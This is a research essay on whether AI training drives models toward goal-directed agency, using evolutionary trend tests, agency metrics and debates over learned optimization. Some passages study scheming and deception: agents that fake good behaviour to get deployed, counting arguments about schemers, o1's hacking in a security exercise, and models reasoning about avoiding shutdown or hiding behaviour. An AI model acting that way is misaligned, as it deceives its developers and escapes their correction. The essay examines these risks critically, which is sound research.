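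Polyworld has a similar bias. In *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function*, Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues measured clustering, which is how often neurons that connect to the same neuron also connect to each other. Even in runs without selection, clustering was higher than in randomly wired networks of the same size, probably because the genome specifies neurons in groups. Comparing evolved networks only with randomly wired ones would therefore have overstated the effect of selection. Compared with the paired runs without selection, selection raised clustering only between about steps 1,000 and 11,000.

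### Complexity without agency

Polyworld clearly shows that neural complexity can increase without a matching increase in agency. The agents with the most complex networks spun in circles. The random runs ended with more complexity than the normal ones, but their agents never learned to distribute themselves according to the food. If Yaeger and colleagues had tracked foraging instead of complexity, the random runs would probably never have overtaken the normal ones. They didn't measure how far ahead the agents planned, and the agents had little reason to plan because the food patches never moved. An agent could do well by staying in one patch and frequently trying to eat and mate. Polyworld therefore shows that selection can raise a trait and then hold it steady, but it doesn't show whether agency in AI systems has a similar plateau, or how high it would be.

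### Random rewards as a control

Reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to survival and breeding in Polyworld. The closest equivalent of a random run is to train two copies of a model on the same prompts for the same number of updates, one with real rewards and the other with rewards set by coin flips. Instead of flipping coins, researchers can shuffle the real rewards among the answers, which keeps the number of rewarded answers the same. If agency rises only in the copy with real rewards, the increase depends on what those rewards favor. If it rises equally in both, something else about the training caused it.

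This kind of control experiment is harder to run for text prediction. Scrambling the order of the words would remove any benefit from planning, but a network trained on scrambled text could learn little more than how common each word is. If that network didn't plan, the result would not be evidence about ordinary text prediction, because the network would lack language as well.

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model's score even when the rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic scoring, describe a case in which random rewards raised a model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that independent random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so they can't teach a model the answers. The gains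 must come partly from what the model can already almost do. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two saved versions of one model on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained an average of 13.7 percentage points in arithmetic, while the earlier one gained 2.9.

Part of the remaining force comes from the training method. Many methods use clipping, which limits how far an update can change the probability of each token. With coin-flip rewards, upward and downward pushes should roughly cancel out. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping upsets this balance and makes a model more deterministic, so it gives its most likely answers more often. They find that this alone doesn't explain the better scores, but it could still distort a test for agency. If a model's most likely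 answers already involve planning, random rewards could make it plan more often, and a researcher who subtracted the control run's result would miss that effect of training.

The two designs also start from different points. Polyworld's founders had almost minimal networks, but a language model that receives random rewards has already learned from a vast amount of text. Both copies of the model begin with whatever agency that earlier training produced, so the control can isolate the effect of the latest rewards but not of training as a whole.

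## Applying the tests to AI: what to measure and what each reading predicts

To compare a model with its parent, or with a copy that received random rewards, researchers need a measure of agency that works the same way on both. Agency has no scale as obvious as the body mass Alroy used, so researchers infer it from a model's behavior, the activity inside its network, or the length of the tasks it can finish. With all three methods, they can mistake a more capable model for a more agentic one. Because new models are usually more capable than their parents, that mistake would look like a driven trend.

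### Goal-directedness as predictability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A researcher names an outcome that the system might be pursuing and works out how something that pursued it would act. The score is the amount by which this predicts the system's choices better than random guessing does:

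MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, the probability that it takes each action in each situation. In situation *s*, it takes action *d* out of *n* possible actions. The sum is over all the decisions in a run, and E is the average over the runs that π produces. The reference policy π′ is the behavior we would expect from something that pursued the outcome with a given level of skill. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing except the goal and the skill.

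In their example, a mouse has a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best reference policy does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

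The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices like the mouse's allow a score of up to 6.9, so a parent and child can be compared only on the same task. The score also depends heavily on which outcome the researcher names. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for "pursuing" its own actions, so it would be pointless to score a language model on how well it pursues the text it writes.

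MEG doesn't measure how far ahead a system plans. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system influences a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high on the nearer outcome as on the distant one. A high score for tomorrow's outcome could therefore come from a system that plans for tomorrow or for next week. The method is also hard to apply to large systems, and MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on a grid of 40 squares.

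### Goals and plans inside the network

Following a memorized route and following a planned one can produce identical behavior, so evidence of planning may have to come from inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moves step by step toward a goal square on a grid. The model receives the entire grid as text. The grids range in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes.

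The model chose a best move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task itself. But objects that only looked like goals distracted it. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went toward it.

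The researchers trained a probe to find out how the model represented the grid. The probe was a small separate network that predicted what each square contained from the model's activations, the numbers the model's units produce as it works. It identified about 70 to 76 percent of squares correctly. Its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average.

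The researchers then checked the model's moves against this decoded map. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded map, so the model may often have been pursuing the goal with a faulty map. Some of these matches are probably coincidental, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal. The share of matches was 88 percent in fairly open grids but only 37 percent in mazes.

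Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time and the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 percent and 0.1 percent. The 0.1 percent baseline is too low, because real paths often continue in the same direction, and simply guessing that they will would also beat it. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy rose to 66.5 percent for the first move but fell for sequences of five or more.

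A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing activations one layer at a time, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The decoded plans are therefore suggestive, but the experiment doesn't establish that they guided the model's moves.

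Probe design also affects the result, since a two-layer probe read long plans better than a one-layer probe. In a trend test, researchers would have to use the same design for parent and child but train a new probe for each model, because further training can change how a network stores the same information.

### The length of tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon." According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), this is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model can complete on its own at a given success rate. The measure suits comparisons between generations of models because it puts very different systems on one scale.

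*The Autonomous Agency Scale* classifies a time horizon as a ceiling on how much a system can accomplish once someone has told it to act. A time horizon differs from a planning horizon because a model might finish an eight-hour task by responding to one error message after another, without planning far ahead.

Better reliability alone can also lengthen the time horizon. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps, and any mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 69-step task about half the time. If training halves its error rate, it will finish a 138-step task about half the time, without being more goal-directed or planning further ahead. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, and recovering is part of being goal-directed, so a longer time horizon is some evidence of agency. But we can't tell from the time horizon alone how much of an increase comes from better recovery and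 how much from fewer mistakes.

### How capability can imitate a drive

MEG has a similar problem. If a mouse always heads for where it smells cheese, but its nose is wrong one time in five, its moves score 0.19 against the cheese's true position. With a nose that is wrong only one time in twenty, it scores 0.49, although it pursues the cheese exactly as before. If every child in 30 parent-child pairs had a better nose than its parent, all 30 children would score higher than their parents, and a researcher would see an overwhelming drive toward goal-directedness that didn't exist.

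Everitt and colleagues correct for capability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its full ability:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

Suppose random actions earn 20 points. A parent that could earn 60 earns 50, which is 30 of the 40 points available above random, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. Its child could earn 80 and earns 65, which is 45 of 60, or 0.75 again. The child scores 15 points more than its parent but is no more goal-directed. If the child had earned 60, it would still have outscored its parent, but its goal-directedness would have been lower, at 0.67.

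Real models show the same separation. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement of blocks when that was the whole task. When it also had to choose the arrangement, it did no better than other models, so it received a lower score for goal-directedness. Models also ranked in roughly the same order across Everitt and colleagues' four main tasks, which suggests the measure captures a fairly stable property.

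The correction depends on an accurate estimate of full ability, which comes from testing each part of the task separately. If a model performs below its ability on those tests too, researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also covers only goals that the researcher sets in the prompt. A model could become more directed toward a goal it acquired in training, and the score would not reflect this or would even fall.

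### Can anyone measure goals?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model the researcher chose fits a system. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. The same run fits all of these goals. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

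Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals have a recognizable form inside networks, because different networks can achieve the same thing in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect one detector to work on every network, but it is weaker evidence against the grid-world probes, which used activations instead of weights and only had to work on one network.

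Another objection, from *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), is that inferring agency only from outward behavior is circular, because behavior then defines agency and imitation counts as the real thing. This matters little for goal-directedness in the sense of how a system chooses and adjusts its actions, but it is more serious for planning, which happens inside the system.

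Some arbitrariness can be acceptable in trend tests because they depend only on the direction of a difference. If researchers define the goal too narrowly, for example, the same narrow definition applies to both parent and child. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful in practice, in suitable settings, if researchers state their assumptions.

The direction of change can still depend on the goal. A model trained further on software repair may look more goal-directed than its parent when it edits code, and less so when it negotiates a price. A rise is therefore convincing only if it appears across several goals that the researchers chose before they saw any scores.

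Combining several traits into one score creates a similar problem. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, and find it hard to rank systems on a single scale. A child might plan further ahead than its parent but give up on its goals more easily. In a combined score, whether that pair counted as a rise or a fall would depend on the weights. It is better to count rises and falls in goal-directedness separately from those in planning horizon.

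### Lineages, pairs and floors in AI

Once researchers have a measure, they have to decide which systems to compare. The right comparison differs across the three levels at which agency might increase.

| Level | Lineage | Parent-child pair | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | The saved checkpoints of one network | An earlier and a later checkpoint | The untrained network, which acts at random |
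| Models built from other models | A base model and its descendants | A model and another that a developer made directly from it | A descendant that pursues nothing and plans nothing, such as a one-step classifier |
| All models in use | Every family of models, including those with one member | All known pairs, from all developers | The simplest systems in use, such as image labelers |

As in biology, researchers should compare a parent model with its descendant only if the parent starts well above the minimum level of agency, which rules out the untrained network as a parent. When studying all models in use, they also have to account for the models that developers introduce and withdraw.

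Families of models can be large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees from records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One tree began with a language model from IBM and contained 147 models across five generations.

Researchers can often run the parent model instead of estimating its traits, as biologists must. But parentage isn't always public, and inferring it from weights is unreliable. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tested this kind of inference on image models whose ancestry was known. When the descendants differed in details such as the learning rate, a score that penalizes both missed and false matches fell as low as 0.

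### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Unlike mutations in nature, the changes developers make to models are deliberate. Laufer and colleagues found signs of this in the descriptions that developers publish with their models, which list traits such as languages, task and license. If children differed from their parent at random, each should resemble the parent more than it resembles its siblings. Instead, siblings resembled each other more, apparently because developers had changed them in similar ways. This makes it plausible that siblings also gain or lose agency together, but doesn't show that they do, because the study compared descriptions rather than behavior.

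Models can also acquire traits from outside their own family. Developers sometimes merge the weights of several models or train one model on another's answers. Text written by models also enters the data that later models learn from, as Dalla Riva (2026) points out in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. If many developers train on text in which one successful agent plans its work, agency could rise in dozens of families at once. These rises would look like independent evidence of a drive, even though they came from one source.

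### What each reading predicts

With these limits in mind, the two readings make different predictions about what researchers should find.

| Evidence | If training drives agency | If training only permits agency |
|---|---|---|
| The least agentic models over time | New models of even the simplest kinds become more agentic | Models near the floor keep appearing |
| Pairs well above the floor | Agency rises in most pairs, across many kinds of training | Agency rises in some kinds of training and falls in others, with no common direction |
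| Planning beyond the reward horizon | Common, and increases with training | Absent, or occasional with no general tendency to increase |
| Training on tasks that need no planning | Agency rises anyway | Agency stays the same or falls |
| Continued training after success | Agency keeps rising after the task score levels off | Agency levels off or falls |
| Larger models with the same objective | More agentic, even after correcting for capability | More capable, but more agentic only if the objective rewards it |

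Training on tasks that need no planning would provide some of the clearest evidence, because the reward would not favor agency. Such tasks are hard to find, since even text prediction may reward a network for preparing early for later words. Researchers can remove that benefit with myopic training, which never rewards a computation for helping later steps. If planning survived myopic training, that would be strong evidence that training drives systems toward agency.

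The least agentic models are weaker evidence, for the same reason that surviving microbes are in biology. People will still want spam filters and image labelers, and copies of old models can stay in use indefinitely.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) provides some evidence about continued training. The researchers gave the same 76 prompts to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, at each of 16 checkpoints in the training that comes after text prediction. Another model judged whether the answers contained reasoning about strategies that could serve almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior.

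The share of such answers rose from 25 percent at the first checkpoint to 46 percent after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12 percent by the end of training. A steady push toward agency should not produce that fall. But the measure is a rough proxy, since a model can describe a strategy without pursuing it, or stop describing it without any change in its goals. The 46 percent figure is also uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 percent at the end.

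A larger version of the model, with 32 billion weights instead of 7 billion, gave more of these answers both at the first checkpoint (36 percent) and at the end (22 percent). This fits the prediction that, if training drives agency, larger models will be more agentic. But it is a single comparison, and the larger model may have understood the scenarios better.

### A sign test on 30 pairs

The simplest way to analyze parent-child pairs is a sign test, which counts rises and falls and ignores their size. If rises and falls are equally likely, the number of rises in 30 pairs has the same distribution as the number of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin. The test's *p*-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

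Suppose researchers choose 30 pairs well above the floor and find 24 rises and 6 falls. Thirty flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about once in 700 tries (*p* ≈ 0.001), so the researchers can reasonably conclude that rises are more common. If they find 17 rises and 13 falls, *p* is about 0.6, and chance easily explains the difference.

The second result doesn't establish that the trend is passive. If agency rises in 60 percent of all such pairs, a sample of 30 would show a significant excess of rises (*p* < 0.05) less than one time in five. Measurement errors make a weak drive even harder to detect, because they make some rises look like falls and vice versa.

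The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 30 children came from only 5 parents, with 6 children each, and that siblings always changed in the same direction. The 24 rises and 6 falls would then amount to 4 families that rose and 1 that fell. That gives a *p* of about 0.4, so the result would no longer be evidence for a drive.

Alparslan and colleagues compare checkpoints similarly but count prompts within one lineage. Between the first checkpoint and step 200, 22 prompts began to produce the relevant reasoning and 6 stopped. Between the first checkpoint and the last, 3 began and 13 stopped. A sign test gives a *p* of about 0.004 for the rise and about 0.02 for the fall, so the choice of endpoint would reverse the conclusion. Both results come from one run, so we can't infer from them what happens in most runs.

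### When developers supply the drive

Even 24 rises in 30 independent pairs wouldn't show that training itself favors agency, because developers choose the tasks. Suppose agency rises in every model trained on long tasks and falls in every model trained to give brief answers. Researchers will then find 24 rises and 6 falls if developers choose long tasks for 24 of the 30 child models, but an even split if developers choose them for only 15.

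Choosing among finished models can have the same effect. Suppose each training run is as likely to lower agency as to raise it, and the developer trains three versions of each child and releases the most agentic one. The released model will be less agentic than its parent only if all three versions are, which happens one time in eight. On average, about 26 of 30 parent-child pairs will show a rise. With two versions, the average is 22.5.

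Laufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in model licenses, which training can't change. When a child model's license differed from its parent's, the child's was usually less restrictive. A single ordering of the 20 most common licenses fits 84 percent of the changes. Developers' decisions alone can therefore produce a strong trend, and Everitt and colleagues think developers already have plenty of incentives to make models more goal-directed.

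Researchers can separate the two causes by grouping the pairs according to each developer's goal. If agency also rose in translation models and classifiers, whose developers didn't need it, the choice of task would be a poor explanation. To rule out selection among finished models, researchers would have to measure rejected versions as well as released ones. Few developers publish rejected versions, so the cleanest tests are experiments in which researchers train the models themselves and keep every one.

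## Arguments that training favors agency, and the replies

When a coding agent's first repair fails, it tries another. Selection could explain this habit, if persistent runs earned more reward during training and the updates strengthened whatever produced them. Inductive bias could also explain it, if a network learns one general method of trying options more easily than thousands of separate responses that would score equally well. Or the model could have learned the habit by imitation, from text in which programmers keep trying.

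These causes would produce different trends. Selection raises agency only while more agency earns more reward. An inductive bias can raise agency even where it earns no extra reward, which would be a drive of McShea's fourth kind. Imitation brings a model to the level of agency in its training text, and then the trend stops.

### Long tasks and persistence

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known argument from selection. When people remarked that language models didn't seem to want anything, he answered that they were also bad at long tasks, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

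Soares argues that long tasks in the real world bring unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched targets after each obstacle would rarely finish, so a reliable system has to keep returning to the same target. Soares defines "wanting" an outcome as bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it wins however its opponent moves. Soares concludes that any system that is good at long tasks will behave as if it wants things.

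Soares calls the point almost tautological, and it is hard to dispute for tasks like a lengthy software repair. But the argument applies only to tasks with many obstacles, and it supports only as much goal-directedness as those tasks need. The model doesn't have to plan far ahead, and it may drop its goal when the task ends. A translation model meets few such obstacles, so the argument gives no reason to expect its agency to rise. The view that training only permits agency also predicts no rise in this case.

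Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplements. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they again define wanting by behavior and say that making AI systems capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* adds that companies will keep pushing for AI that can solve harder problems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, but think a cure for aging would take a dogged, strategic system. If agency increases for this reason, the cause is the developers' choice of tasks.

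They also claim that "driven" behavior "comes automatically" in training. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which showed such behavior in a computer-security exercise although OpenAI had trained it to solve generic puzzles, not to hack. If persistence learned on one kind of task regularly spread to others, training would increase agency even on tasks that didn't reward it. One incident can't establish that this happens regularly, and the puzzles probably rewarded persistence too, since a model that tries a second approach when the first fails will solve more of them.

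*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could falsify. This criticism is fair for the definition of wanting, which no observation could contradict. But the claim that persistence spreads is testable. It would be false if models trained on hard puzzles gave up on unrelated tasks as readily as they did before that training.

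### Does agency need to be selected for?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo sees agency as a set of capabilities, such as planning and keeping to a coherent goal, that a system develops only if training selects for them. He can imagine language models that have none of these capabilities but answer questions no human can. The human visual system similarly does very useful processing without being especially goal-directed.

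Ngo also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for computers, and vice versa, so scientific reasoning might be easier to build than goals and desires. We see understanding the world and changing it as closely linked, but perhaps only because evolution selected our ancestors for acting on what they understood.

The visual system is an imperfect example, since it evolved as part of an animal that does pursue goals. Image labelers are a better one, because they have become very accurate while showing almost no agency. But Ngo expects that goals learned on small training tasks could extend to larger scales, just as people now pursue aims that lie centuries ahead although evolution never selected for caring about such distant outcomes. In that case, selection would be needed to start the process, but systems could then come to plan further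 ahead than the period over which they were rewarded. The central claim would fail if agency regularly increased in training that gave it no advantage.

Thane Ruthenis went further in discussion of *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis's forecast that known methods won't lead to human-level general AI. Ruthenis argued that ordinary training doesn't tend to teach language models agency at all. People found early on that adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt could improve a model's reasoning. Nobody had found a similar trick that made a base model pursue goals, and Ruthenis thought someone would have if base models had that ability.

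If a prompt fails to bring out an ability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Another participant replied that prompts didn't bring out long, self-correcting reasoning either. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did, and afterward about a thousand worked examples were enough to bring it out in other models. Reinforcement learning has also turned language models into agents that work for hours, so the claim no longer holds for training as a whole. It may still hold for text prediction. Agency appeared once training rewarded it, which fits Ngo's view.

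### Different motives with equal reward

Even strong selection may not determine how agentic a system becomes. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explain why with their behavioral selection model, which treats a trained model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. When an action earns reward, training strengthens the patterns that favored it. A motive therefore gains influence if it leads to rewarded behavior, whatever its aim.

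Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for passing tests and for pleasing an automated rater. One version has only narrow habits, such as fixing whatever a failed test reports. Another aims for a high score. A third aims to maximize the number of paperclips in the distant future, and it earns reward now so that the developer will deploy it. If all three write the same code, they earn the same reward, and training strengthens their motives equally, even though the first hardly plans at all and the third plans years ahead.

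Rewarding each step separately, as MONA does, wouldn't remove the third agent, because that agent would earn the new reward instead. Its goal lies outside training under either reward scheme.

Something other than reward must then determine which motives the model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several candidates, including what the model learned from text prediction. A bias toward simplicity might favor a single general motive, which could take fewer weights to represent than hundreds of habits. A bias toward speed might favor the habits, because they work without any reasoning about distant goals. Chance also matters, since many current models probably finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating that would raise their reward, simply because the models never happened to try them.

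Varied training can make selection favor agency. In an unfamiliar task, an agent with only narrow habits may have none that fits, while an agent that wants a high score can work out what to do. The second agent then earns more reward, so training strengthens its motive. Models would therefore become more agentic as developers add new kinds of tasks, but a developer who uses only a few scoring methods might never create the difference in reward. If models trained on very varied tasks were no more goal-directed in unfamiliar situations than equally capable models trained on only a few tasks, that would count against the effect.

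### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions. They call this knowledge a world model.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, it always sees which state it is in, and the probabilities that govern the environment never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

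Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone who can observe only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that handles goals of depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) gives an equally accurate estimate if it handles goals of depth 501. So even an agent that usually fails must have accurate knowledge if it handles long enough goals.

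The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70 percent of the time. The robot can press a left button and then aim for the door to open at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or press a right button and aim for more than *k* openings. If *k* is 50, a perfect robot presses the right button, and if *k* is 90, it presses the left one. As *k* rises, it switches buttons at about 70, which reveals the probability that an attempt succeeds.

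Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered world model's average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of subgoals the agent could handle. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

They also proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes without a world model. Such an agent's choices put no useful limits on the probabilities.

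*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. If a partly random agent's chance of success is always within 10 percent of the best possible, it must pick the likelier of two bets more than half the time once that bet's chance exceeds about 56 percent. The point where its preference switches therefore still reveals the probability, though less precisely. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

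These theorems establish what an agent must have learned if it already achieves goals that take many steps. Because they assume goal-directed behavior, they can't show that training will produce it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorems also don't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. A system can predict how its surroundings change without pursuing any goal, as a weather model does.

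Training could still drive systems toward agency indirectly. Richens and colleagues suggest that a world model learned on some tasks could help an agent with tasks it never trained on. If so, training on a few long tasks might help an agent plan for many others. This would be less plausible if agents whose choices reveal an accurate world model did no better than other agents on unfamiliar goals.

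### When search beats stored responses

An agent can achieve a goal by storing the right response to each situation or by searching, which means comparing possible actions and choosing the one that scores best on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training would produce a system that searches. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies, and suggest that training settles on the amount of search *x* that maximizes

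(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Here *P* is the total optimization that training supplies, and *N* is the number of situations, each of which needs its own policy. Learning to search with *x* bits uses *f*(*x*) bits of training. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into stored responses and must be divided among all *N* situations, while the search is fully available in each one. Better search is therefore worth learning as long as one more bit of it takes fewer than *N* bits of training.

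Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*².

| Number of situations | Bits per situation from stored responses alone | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10,000.25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search makes almost no difference with 10 situations, but with 1,000 it gives ten times as much optimization per situation, and training should put all of its optimization into search. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to the difference between plants, which rely on fairly simple responses that evolution tuned, and animals, which can work out what to do in new surroundings.

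They call the formula a toy model. It assumes that no two situations share a useful response and that learning to search takes the same resources however many situations there are. The most important assumption for a forecast about training is that training finds the best mix of stored responses and search. But training improves a network in small steps, and a half-formed search may be useless. A network could keep using stored responses even where the formula shows that search would score better, because every small change toward search makes the network worse.

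In this form, the argument is that training selects for search because search scores higher. If so, models trained on varied tasks should plan more, with no general rise elsewhere. In a game like tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so search would not improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could make learned search less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one.

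The argument from compression concerns inductive bias. Suppose a network has to solve only one maze, and the route has 1,000 junctions with two exits each. Storing the route takes 1,000 bits, while a general method for finding a way through any maze might take only 600. Both would earn the same reward, but a training method biased toward short descriptions would produce the general one, and so a planner, even though the task doesn't require one.

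If networks generally had such a bias, training could increase agency even on narrow tasks, provided that the stored solution was long enough. But other biases could cancel the effect. Searching takes computation each time the system runs, and Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that training would usually favor stored responses because developers spent much more on training than on running their models. That reason is weaker for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers could test for the bias by training networks on a single long maze and then giving them new ones. If the networks solved only the first maze, that would be evidence against the bias.

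### Counting possible goals

Another argument from inductive bias starts from the number of goals a system could have. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers schemers, models that pretend to share their developers' aims in order to gain power later. A model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the training episode, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to behave well for now. Since more goals lead to scheming, training should, other things equal, be more likely to produce a schemer.

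The argument assumes that the model already has goals and can plan, so it can't explain how agency first arises, only what might happen afterward. If the argument were right, planning horizons would often become longer than reward horizons even when training didn't reward this, as the "drive" reading predicts.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that fit those examples, almost none add correctly elsewhere, and one picked at random would get an unseen sum right about once in 20,000 tries. By the counting argument's logic, the network should have failed on new sums, but it learned to add.

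Networks can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but were right less than 53 percent of the time on new data, where guessing gives 50 percent. Networks trained in the ordinary way were right 98.5 percent of the time on new data, although many of the bad solutions lay close by.

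Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments wrongly treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a straight line crosses the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is one in three if two random points on the circle fix its ends, one in two if a random point along a radius fixes its distance from the center, and one in four if a random point inside the circle fixes its midpoint. The chance therefore depends on how the line is chosen. Likewise, the share of possible minds with a certain kind of goal depends on how we list the possibilities, so we have to study the process that selects those minds.

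In a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes replied that counting works if we count a network's possible settings instead of the rules it could learn. Suppose a network has ten switches, and a simple rule needs three of them in particular positions. The other seven are free, so 2⁷ = 128 settings produce that rule. A more complicated rule needs six particular positions, so only 2⁴ = 16 settings produce it. A random setting is therefore eight times as likely to give the simple rule. Counting settings thus predicts that networks will learn simple patterns such as addition. Byrnes thinks it can still predict unwanted goals, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be here" is also a simple specification.

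This repairs the argument's structure, but its conclusion now depends on which solutions are simple for a real network. Belrose and Pope think the evidence on this weighs against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with long chains of reasoning. Deep networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply on a subtle cue. Belrose and Pope also argue that a general planner whose goal can be swapped out is inefficient, since it has to keep information that its present goal doesn't need.

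These points lower the odds that training favors distant goals, but they don't support Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 percent or less for scheming arising spontaneously. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a much longer chain of steps than the network could in one pass. The counting argument would be much weaker if capable planners trained on short episodes consistently showed no sign of pursuing goals beyond the end of an episode.

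### Counting agentic functions

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) counts functions rather than goals. Kapelko concludes that agentic functions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible functions, but that agency will probably emerge spontaneously when developers train large models.

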